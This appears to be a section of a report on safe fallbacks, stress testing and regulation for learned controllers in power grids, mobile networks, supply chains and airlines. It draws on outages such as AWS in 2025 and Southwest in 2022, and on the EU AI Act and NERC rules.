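In October 2025, conventional automation caused a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure in detail. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software keeps DynamoDB's entry in the internet's address system up to date. One program writes plans for the updates, and three independent copies of another program apply them.

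Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was new, but by the time it applied the plan, a second copy had applied a newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with the old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address. The deletion also stopped all three copies from making further updates. Engineers restored the address by hand about two hours and 40 minutes after the failure began.

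That did not end the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had a huge backlog, and each job timed out before it could finish and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, so engineers improvised by limiting new work and restarting machines. Later, automatic health checks started removing working equipment from service because new servers' network connections were not ready, so engineers switched off the automatic removal too.

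A smaller failure in the same outage kept customers out of the AWS support site. AWS had designed the site to bypass a subsystem if it stopped responding, but the subsystem responded with wrong data, so the bypass never started. A monitor for a learned controller needs to detect wrong outputs as well as missing ones.

Afterwards, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity the automatic health checks can remove at once. The same kind of cap would suit a learned controller, since it limits the damage from mistakes nobody predicted.

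### Safe fallbacks for learned network control

Fallback controllers are harder to design for a telecom network than for an aircraft. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that many controllers with different goals act on the same network. One may put equipment to sleep because demand is low, while another relies on that equipment to keep delays short. A decision can be reasonable when one controller makes it and become wrong when another acts. Existing systems mostly handle such conflicts with fixed rules that block some actions or undo changes after performance has dropped.

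Belter and Głąbowski propose attaching to every decision the assumptions it depends on, such as the expected traffic and the equipment available, and reviewing the decision when one of them fails. In a blackout, "mains power available" would be one of the first assumptions to fail, and every decision that depended on it would be reviewed. Their proposal is an early design without test results.

Other researchers have built and tested safety layers for "slicing", which divides a network's capacity among services with different needs. In *SafeSlice* (2025), a safety layer replaces a risky action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. However, it estimates risk with a learned model, which could be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller.

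*SlicePlanner* (2026) rejects actions that break rules it has learned about the network, and it performed well as traffic increased in tests with real radio signals. When live measurements contradict its rules often enough, it starts exploring again and builds new ones. That suits a network whose traffic changes over months. In an emergency, exploring would mean experimenting on people trying to call for help, so an operator should probably switch to fixed settings instead.

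The most informative tests come from other kinds of network control. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, studied three learned controllers, which choose video quality, set how fast to send data, and distribute jobs among servers. They searched for conditions $e$ with the largest regret:

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

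$J(\pi; e)$ is the learned controller's total reward in those conditions, and the first term is the highest total reward that any of several standard, hand-written methods achieves. If a cable breaks and nothing gets through, every method scores zero, so the regret is also zero. The search therefore finds avoidable failures instead of situations where every method fails.

The study found that all three controllers performed 43–64% worse than a simple method under the same conditions. On one fast link that occasionally lost data, the learned controller slowed down so much that it delivered 94% less data than a standard method. In one case, the job-distributing controller sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

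Hè and colleagues then compared each controller's decisions with those of the method that had succeeded and turned the differences into short rules, such as "send faster when these readings occur together". The rules did not affect the controller at other times. They closed 79–85% of the gap in the first round and slightly improved normal performance, whereas retraining on the difficult cases often made it worse.

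These results support combining the handover and stay-in-control views by keeping the learned controller running and using simple rules to correct it where it is known to be weak. They also undermine the assumption that a learned controller will at least match a simple one in difficult conditions. But the search covers only conditions the operator considers realistic. If the operator rules out heavy data loss, which a disaster may cause, the search will miss any weaknesses there.

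### How a forecast becomes an order

Supply chains work much more slowly. A retailer's software forecasts sales of each product, then orders enough to bring stock up to a target. If $d_t$ is sales in week $t$, $\hat d_t$ is the forecast and the target $S_t$ is $k$ weeks of forecast sales, the order is

$$q_t = d_t + (S_t - S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = k\,\hat d_t$$

The shop orders what it sold, plus or minus any change in its target. Suppose orders take three weeks to arrive and the shop wants an extra week's stock in reserve, so $k$ is 4. It forecasts sales by averaging the last two weeks. Sales are normally 100 packs a week, but in week 1 people panic and buy 200.

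| Week | Sales | Forecast | Target stock, including orders on the way | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 50 | 125 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 75 | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50 |

Sales double for a week, but the order quadruples and then falls to zero for two weeks. The 400 packs arrive in week 4, when sales are back to normal. The supplier sees only the orders, so its own forecast will be even further off. Supply-chain researchers call this growing swing the bullwhip effect.

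Chen, Drezner and colleagues worked out its size in 2000. If sales vary independently from week to week and the forecast averages the last $p$ weeks, the variance of orders is at least

$$1 + \frac{2k}{p} + \frac{2k^2}{p^2}$$

times the variance of sales. For this shop, that is 13. Averaging ten weeks would reduce it to about 2.1, but the forecast would then take ten weeks to catch up with a lasting change. A learned forecast is usually more accurate than an average, but it has the same problem whenever it reacts strongly to recent sales.

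A simple fallback works well here. If the shop fixes its target at 400 packs, as in the base-stock rule, it orders what it sold and adds nothing to the swing. But if sales rise permanently to 140 a week, 400 packs is less than three weeks' supply, and the shop will run out before new orders arrive. A planner has to notice and raise the target, and there is usually time for that in a supply chain.

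Reinforcement learning can also choose the orders directly. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon, describes a system that trained in a simulator built from past records and did better than conventional methods in simulations and real use. The simulator assumed that Amazon's orders do not affect demand. This is usually reasonable but may be wrong in a panic, because empty shelves make people buy more when they get the chance.

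### Spring 2020

In March 2020, shoppers around the world stocked up on toilet paper, hand sanitiser and basic foods. Part of the rise in demand was temporary hoarding, but part of it lasted. The manufacturer Georgia-Pacific estimated that a household at home all day would use about 40% more toilet paper than usual. In the first weeks, no one could tell from sales figures alone how much of the increase would last.

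MIT Technology Review reported in May 2020 that an automated stock system at a company supplying sauces to Indian retailers had failed when customers started ordering in bulk. The system's forecasts no longer matched sales, and engineers had to intervene. Empty shelves made such problems worse, because a shop that has run out of a product records no sales of it. A model that treats zero sales as zero demand will underestimate demand, just as an electricity demand model does when it learns from meter readings taken during forced power cuts.

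Companies overrode their normal systems with blunt rules. Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, limited customers to three of any item. Amazon stopped accepting most non-essential goods from outside sellers into its US and European warehouses for about three weeks, to make room for household staples and medical supplies. Both companies judged which needs should come first, and they didn't need a better forecast to do so.

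This is good evidence for the advisory view in cases where a few decisions can cover thousands of products. People set a limit or a priority and automated systems applied it, which was far easier than correcting each product's order by hand.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

The storm that surprised PJM and the Tennessee Valley Authority in December 2022 also disrupted flights across the US. Other airlines recovered within days, but Southwest Airlines recovered more slowly because its staff had to make too many decisions one at a time. It cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation.

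Southwest's crew-scheduling system, which was conventional optimisation software, could rearrange upcoming flights but could not cope with so many changes to flights that had already gone wrong. The airline lost track of where many of its crews were. Pilots and flight attendants had to phone in, some waiting for hours, while schedulers matched crews to aircraft by hand. New cancellations kept undoing the schedulers' work before they could finish.

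Suppose a storm creates 300 crew problems an hour and the schedulers can solve 200. The backlog grows by 100 an hour. Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule to about a third for several days. In this example, a similar cut might reduce new problems to 100 an hour, and the backlog would then shrink by 100 an hour. The airline could do this because a parked aircraft is safe, though the cancellations ruined passengers' holidays.

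Grid operators cannot slow down in this way, and their staff can also make only so many decisions an hour. A plan to fall back on manual control should therefore state how many decisions an hour it requires, and staff should practise at that rate.

### Marks & Spencer, 2025

After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer took some of its systems offline and stopped taking online orders for clothing and homeware for more than six weeks. Its food shops stayed open, but staff had to do work by hand that computers normally did.

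Marks & Spencer told investors that less food was available in its shops and that waste and logistics costs had risen. Shortages and waste at the same time suggest that food was going to the wrong places, which good replenishment software prevents. The company expected the attack to reduce its annual operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other measures.

AI did not cause this failure either, but switching off a learned replenishment system would have similar effects. People took over and kept the shops open, at considerable cost. A simple automatic rule running on separate computers, such as repeating last week's deliveries, might have done better, provided the attackers could not reach it.

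### Comparing the sectors

| System | Time available | Is there a safe pause? | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission grid | Seconds in a cascade, minutes between restart steps, sometimes hours before a storm | No, because supply and demand must always match | Everyone connected, including people who depend on medical equipment |
| Mobile network | Milliseconds for radio scheduling, minutes in a surge of calls, hours on batteries | Partly: engineers can freeze many settings, but emergency calls cannot wait | People who need help and cannot call for it |
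| Airline schedule | Hours | Yes, once aircraft are on the ground | Passengers and crews |
| Retail supply chain | Days or weeks | Usually, except for medicines and fresh food | The retailer and its suppliers at first, then customers who cannot shop elsewhere |

The case for using AI as an adviser is strongest in supply chains, because planners usually have days to think and can undo a bad order. Even there, this arrangement works only if people set general rules and leave individual orders to software. In mobile networks, people can decide on priorities and on when to switch to battery mode, but the fastest decisions have to stay automatic. The simplest fallback for these networks is often the standard method that the learned controller replaced, which engineers already understand. Grid operators have the least time and can't safely pause the system, so a learned controller's success in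 a warehouse is weak evidence that one would be safe in a grid control room.

The last column matters when engineers choose a controller's reward. A retailer that runs out of stock loses sales, so it has its own reason to penalise shortages. A mobile operator saves money every night that a cell sleeps, but the caller bears most of the harm if an emergency call fails. If the operator sets the penalty $\lambda$ by its own costs, $\lambda$ will be too low, and the controller will put too many cells to sleep even if it learns its task perfectly.

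## How emergency behaviour is tested, and what regulators require

A company that bases its controller's penalties on its own costs may also test the controller mostly on ordinary nights, when the controller saves money. Regulators and customers need to know what it would do in an emergency. Engineers test this with methods ranging from inexpensive simulations to drills on live equipment. Simulations can cover thousands of emergencies but leave out much of the real grid, while live drills use the real grid but almost never take place during a real emergency.

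### Simulators and recordings

Most testing starts in a simulator such as Grid2Op, which can run thousands of scenarios with different loads and outages. These tests are useful for ruling controllers out, because one that overloads lines in a simplified grid is unlikely to do better on a real one. Passing is weaker evidence, because Grid2Op's five-minute steps are too long to show a collapse that takes seconds, and an episode ends when a blackout begins, so the controller's behaviour during the blackout isn't tested.

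Engineers can also replay a past event by feeding its recorded measurements to the controller at their original speed. A replay of the 28 April 2025 blackout would show whether a detector raises an alarm at 12:03, when the first large oscillation began, or only after the Granada transformer tripped. The recording includes the noise and gaps that simulators tend to leave out.

However, a recording doesn't change in response to the controller's actions. If the controller connected a reactor at 12:32, the recorded voltages would keep rising as if it had done nothing. Engineers can instead build a simulation that reproduces the event and let the controller act in it, but once the controller does something that wasn't done in the real event, they can't check the simulated results against the recording.

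Developers also know how past events ended. If they adjust a detector until it catches the Iberian blackout, the blackout has become part of its training data. A fairer test uses an event that happened after they stopped changing the software.

### Searching for failures

Random testing can easily miss a rare weakness. Suppose a controller fails only when three particular lines are out at once, on a grid with 46 lines and transformers. That is one of 15,180 possible three-part combinations, and engineers would need about 45,000 random tests for a 95% chance of testing it. A search program changes the conditions a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring the controller closer to failure, so it may find the combination in far fewer runs. The search by Hè and colleagues found serious weaknesses in all three network controllers they studied.

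Engineers can't calculate a controller's failure rate from a search for failures. If 40 of 500 runs fail, the failure rate is not 8%, because the program was searching for scenarios that cause failures. If it finds none, it may have searched the wrong scenarios.

The same technique can produce extreme weather for a test. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022. They used a weather model that can calculate how each starting value affects the later forecast. Over 1,000 rounds, they adjusted the starting conditions to strengthen the storm near where Hurricane Sandy struck the US coast in 2012, with a penalty for large changes. The altered Fiona turned west and reached the coast as a stronger storm than Sandy, with a lower central pressure (919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940).

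A power grid operator could use such a storm to test a controller on an event that is physically plausible but has never happened. The storm's probability is unknown but probably low, since none of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything like it. The model's cells were also about 300 km wide, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. With smaller cells, the storm weakened to a central pressure of 929 hectopascals, still stronger than Hurricane Sandy.

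### Sampling rare events

Rare-event sampling can provide both extreme events and their probabilities. Suppose a heatwave develops in three stages, each with a 10% chance of following from the one before. Only one ordinary simulation in 1,000 would produce it. With sampling, researchers start 100 simulations, drop the 90 that fail to reach the first stage and make ten slightly different copies of each of the others. Each copy counts as a tenth of a simulation. They do the same after the second stage, so each copy then counts as a hundredth. About ten of the last 100 produce the heatwave, which gives the correct probability:

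$$\frac{10 \times \frac{1}{100}}{100} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

Choosing which simulations to copy is the difficult part, because today's temperature is a poor predictor of a heatwave weeks away. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI weather model to predict which simulations would produce extreme heat, and a physics-based climate model to run them. The French grid operator RTE partly funded the work.

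With 400 simulations, researchers accurately estimated the intensity of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. They checked the estimates against 50,000 ordinary simulations. A set of 400 ordinary simulations was reliable only for heatwaves that recur about every 50 years or more often. When the AI model ran the simulations alone, its estimates were wrong even for heat expected every decade or so.

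The check used the same simplified climate model, and Lancelin and colleagues don't address how well that model's extremes match the real world. To test a grid controller, engineers would also have to convert each heatwave into electricity demand. If their demand model leaves out backup heaters, as in the −15 °C example, even a realistic weather sequence will produce an unrealistic test.

### Real equipment and real staff

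In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the controller's actual computer, relays and communication equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. They can cut a cable, delay a message or stop a clock. These tests reveal faults that a purely simulated controller can't have, such as a relay that ignores a command because it arrived late. However, the simulated grid still includes only the physics that engineers modelled.

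In silent running, the controller receives live data and records what it would do, but its commands are not carried out. Engineers can see how often it raises false alarms and how it handles missing readings and maintenance work. They can also compare its choices with the operators' choices. But silent running can't show the combined effect of the controller's actions over time. If it would have opened a breaker at 9:00, the readings at 9:05 still come from a grid in which the breaker is closed. A year of silent running may also include no emergency.

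Live drills test the people, equipment and procedures around the controller. During a quiet period, staff can switch the AI off to see whether the fallback takes over, start a hydroelectric plant without outside power, or try to reach every substation by radio. They may find flat batteries, locked doors or old phone numbers that a simulation would miss. But a drill can't include a real national blackout, and staff usually know they are in a drill.

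### How to read a stress test

The preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows why the details of a stress test matter. Malik tested learned controllers on a simulated grid with 14 connection points after the loss of a line. Some controllers had a shield that simulated each action one step ahead and rejected it if it would overload a line. In the hierarchical version, a learned policy proposed broad changes to the network, and a separate layer checked them before carrying them out. The results are averages over 20 episodes, each lasting up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of grid time.

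| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions rejected per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | None |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

This looks like strong support for the hierarchical design, but Malik's test on a larger grid, with 59 lines, didn't show the same advantage. Every controller lasted all 200 steps, including the one with no shield. Peak load was 88% for that controller and 87% for the hierarchical one with a shield. Malik cites this comparison in favour of combining the two features, but it can't show which controller is safer because they all passed.

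The controllers were also limited to doing nothing or disconnecting one line. When a grid has just lost a line, disconnecting another often makes matters worse, so a controller could do well on the small grid by mostly doing nothing. The results don't include a controller that always did nothing, although that would have been the easiest comparison to run and possibly the most informative.

The shield was also less effective than the preprint suggests. Malik describes safety as guaranteed whatever the learned controller does, but peak load averaged 114% of the limit with the simpler shielded controller. This is probably because the shield replaced rejected actions with doing nothing, which doesn't help if the outage has already overloaded a line.

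The difference between 50 and 200 steps on the small grid is so large that it is probably real. It shows that the hierarchical controller handled one kind of outage on one small grid better than the controller with no shield. It provides little evidence about how the hierarchical controller would perform in storms, with faulty meters or on grids where it has more ways to do damage.

### What a clean record proves

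Even 20 successes in 20 episodes leave room for a high failure rate. If a controller fails in a proportion $p$ of emergencies, the chance that it survives $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%, engineers need enough clean trials that a controller with a 1% failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

$$(1-0.01)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

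After $n$ clean trials, the failure rate is probably below roughly $3/n$, though the exact formula is better when $n$ is small. Twenty clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and five trials, which is Malik's default, are compatible with a rate of up to 45%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the number needed to show a rate below 1% rises from 299 to 473.

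Real extreme events are too rare to provide this many trials. If a region has one every ten years, 300 would take 3,000 years, and engineers would have replaced the software many times by then.

Simulators can easily provide 300 trials, but these may not be independent. Suppose engineers take ten recorded storms and vary each in 30 ways. If a controller fails in one version of a storm, it will probably fail in others. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

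$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each storm and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19, so a clean record would only put the failure rate below about 15%. More storms would help far more than more versions of the same ones.

The result also applies only to the kind of emergency tested. For example, a controller that handles 300 simulated line outages may still fail when a meter freezes.

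Engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing the parts separately. Suppose the grid is in danger only if the monitor misses a problem and the backup relays also fail. Thirty trials of each without a failure would put both failure rates below 10%, and multiplying them gives a combined rate below 1%. But the multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. If both depend on the same meter, one frozen reading can disable them together, and the combined rate could be close to 10%.

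### Test programmes

Few utilities could carry out all these tests alone, so public laboratories are building shared facilities. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the Testing for AI Grid Resilience programme at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory. At its first workshop, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks of AI tools for the grid. The laboratory and its industry partners then started a project called AMARANTH to address concerns about the tools' safety and resilience. They can use the laboratory's own test grid, which runs at up to 138,000 volts and where a mistake can trip real equipment without cutting off the public's power.

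Huffman's account covers plans and facilities but gives no test results. Participation in TAIGR is voluntary, as it is in the cybersecurity programme TAIGR is modelled on. That should encourage vendors to share information, but those with the weakest products have the least reason to take part.

AI-EFFECT, a European Union project that began in 2024, is developing a shared facility for testing AI in energy systems, with sites in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal. Research groups tend to choose their own grids, outages and measures of success, so a shared facility could make their results comparable.

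Idaho National Laboratory has also published questions for utilities to answer before they put AI into service. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) ask whether operators can take control without restarting the system, what monitors the quality of incoming data, and which tests must follow an update. They set no pass marks because they think the right safeguards depend on the consequences of a failure.

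It rates forecasts of demand, generation and weather as "moderate" in consequence, since operators usually have hours to correct a bad one. That is reasonable on most days, but in the December 2022 storm the forecast error coincided with widespread generator failures, and operators had far less spare capacity to correct it.

### A test plan for handover and fallback

A utility could turn these methods into a test plan with specific faults and pass marks. The plan below uses the earlier hypothetical line, which has a 1,000 MW limit and a power station as its fallback.

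| Fault | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Faster storm | Raise the flow by 40 MW a minute instead of the usual 20 | The fallback takes over by 800 MW, and the flow never exceeds 1,000 MW |
| Fallback too weak | Raise the flow by 50 MW a minute | The monitor recognises that the power station can't keep up and uses a stronger remedy before the line overloads |
| Frozen meter | Hold the reading at 850 MW while the true flow rises by 20 MW a minute | The monitor rejects the reading within 2.5 minutes, before the true flow passes 900 MW |
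| Software crash | Stop the AI halfway through a series of actions | A separate device raises the alarm, and the fallback completes or safely reverses the series |
| Lost communications | Cut the link to the data centre and the public phone network | Local control continues, and staff can still reach substations |
| Handover to a person | Start at 850 MW, rising by 10 MW a minute, with an operator who needs 29 minutes | The AI first lowers the flow to 710 MW, and the operator identifies the problem and acts in time |
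| No reply | Have the operator ignore the alarm | The fallback acts by the deadline, and the screen shows that it has |
| Brief recovery | Let the flow drop and then rise again | Control doesn't pass back and forth |

Engineers should run the automatic tests on real control hardware, with at least 300 different cases for each type of emergency to show a failure rate below 1%. They should also combine faults, because a storm that raises the flow may also freeze the meter. Handovers to people take longer to test. Thirty successes in a training simulator would show a failure rate below 10%, provided they involved different operators and problems. Some of these tests should come without warning during a long, uneventful shift, because an operator who has just sat down to be tested is unusually alert.

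The utility should set the pass marks before it sees any results and withhold some test cases from the developers. It should then agree a limit on false handovers and run the controller for a year without letting it control live equipment. If that goes well, the controller can start with limited authority over live equipment, and staff can hold monthly drills in switching to the fallback.

Retraining complicates the test plan because it can change the controller's behaviour in any situation. After each update, engineers should repeat all the automatic tests that involve the learned controller's decisions, but they don't need to repeat tests of the fallback itself.

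### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, intervene in its operation, and stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article also requires that overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI.

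Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both their own and those in their surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The Act sets no number, so a developer could propose a failure rate of 1% or 5% but would have to justify the choice.

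None of these duties applies to grid software yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start to apply on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The EU postponed the date for critical infrastructure from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

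The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also narrowed the rules. AI in the electricity supply counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", which now depends on whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as optimising performance, efficiency or automation don't qualify.

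The Commission had published draft guidelines on the classification in May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. In the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. Demand forecasts, assistants that recommend actions, tools that warn the control room of a likely outage and software that predicts the load on a telecom network are not.

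The Commission reasons that other systems handle safety and the grid can run without these tools. That may be true when a utility first installs one, but less so after five years, when staff have stopped making their own forecasts. The model whose forecast was 600 MW too low at −15 °C would be outside the rules. In one of its own examples, the Commission acknowledges that faulty forecasts of grid imbalances can affect grid stability, but it still excludes such forecasting tools from the rules because the link to harm is indirect.

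None of the electricity examples is a learned controller that operates a grid by itself. Such a controller would probably count as a safety component if its provider sold it to prevent overloads, but it might not if the provider sold it only to reduce congestion costs, even though the same mistake could black out a city in either case. The guidelines are still a draft and predate the July law, so the final version could settle this.

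### Guidance and rules in North America

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance, which isn't binding, advises companies to understand how an AI system could fail, keep people responsible for important decisions and make sure equipment can keep running safely when the AI doesn't work. It also advises strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions. It fits best with the advisory and handover views.

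NERC's reliability standards are binding on grid operators in most of North America. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and verify their restoration plans at least every five years through simulations, tests or analysis of real events. These requirements apply whatever software performs the task, so an operator is still responsible if an AI tool misses an assessment.

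The closest precedent for a learned emergency controller is what NERC calls a remedial action scheme, an automatic system that detects predetermined conditions and responds, for instance by disconnecting customers or power stations. The organization that oversees reliability in the area must review a new scheme before it goes into service. Every five years, planners must check that the grid could withstand a single component failure that makes the scheme operate by mistake. The owners must also test the scheme periodically.

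A learned load-shedding controller would do a similar job, but it has no list of predetermined conditions for reviewers to examine. Reviewers could still test it, limit how much load it can disconnect, and study what would happen if it disconnected that much by mistake. They would also need to decide whether each retraining counts as a change to how the scheme functions, because such changes require a new review. If retraining does count, a controller that engineers retrain every month would hardly ever be in service.

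Companies had 60 days to submit the inventory that New York ordered in September 2026, and they must also disclose their procedures for using AI, according to Utility Dive. The state's Public Service Commission will compare these procedures with common frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include "functional brittleness", which could describe a model that works well until conditions become unfamiliar. Companies must report twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

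An inventory is a sensible start, since a regulator can't ask how systems behave in an emergency without knowing which ones exist. But the type of model is a poor guide to the risk. A simple forecasting model that determines how much reserve to hold may matter more than a chatbot in the control room. The commission could also ask what takes over when each system stops and when staff last tested that backup.

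### Stopping "in a safe state"

Article 14 requires the AI system to halt in a safe state. An industrial robot can do that by standing still, but a power grid has to keep running, so its safety depends on what the equipment does after the software stops.

Suppose a learned controller is discharging a battery at 50 MW when an operator presses the stop button. If the battery also stops, the grid suddenly loses 50 MW. This hardly matters on a 30 GW grid, but on a 500 MW island during a restart, frequency would fall to 49 Hz in under two seconds if nothing else responded. At 49 Hz, the defence plan starts to disconnect customers.

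The battery could instead keep its last setting. But if it has 25 MWh left, it will run out after half an hour, and the island will unexpectedly lose the same 50 MW. A better procedure would reduce the battery's output steadily over 20 minutes while a hydroelectric plant takes over. That would use about 8 MWh, but it works only if the plant has 50 MW to spare and the battery can follow the schedule without the AI.

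For a grid, therefore, a duty to stop safely makes sense only if it means transferring control safely. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that a failing system might switch to conservative, rule-based operation instead of halting. Every device the AI controls needs a fallback, such as a simple local controller, a fixed schedule or a person.

A supplier can build the stop button but can't define the safe state alone, because the safe state depends on the condition of the grid. The grid operator would have to specify what each device does when the button is pressed during normal operation, after the grid has split into islands, and during a restart, then test the button in all three conditions. During a restart, the right response might change after every switching step.
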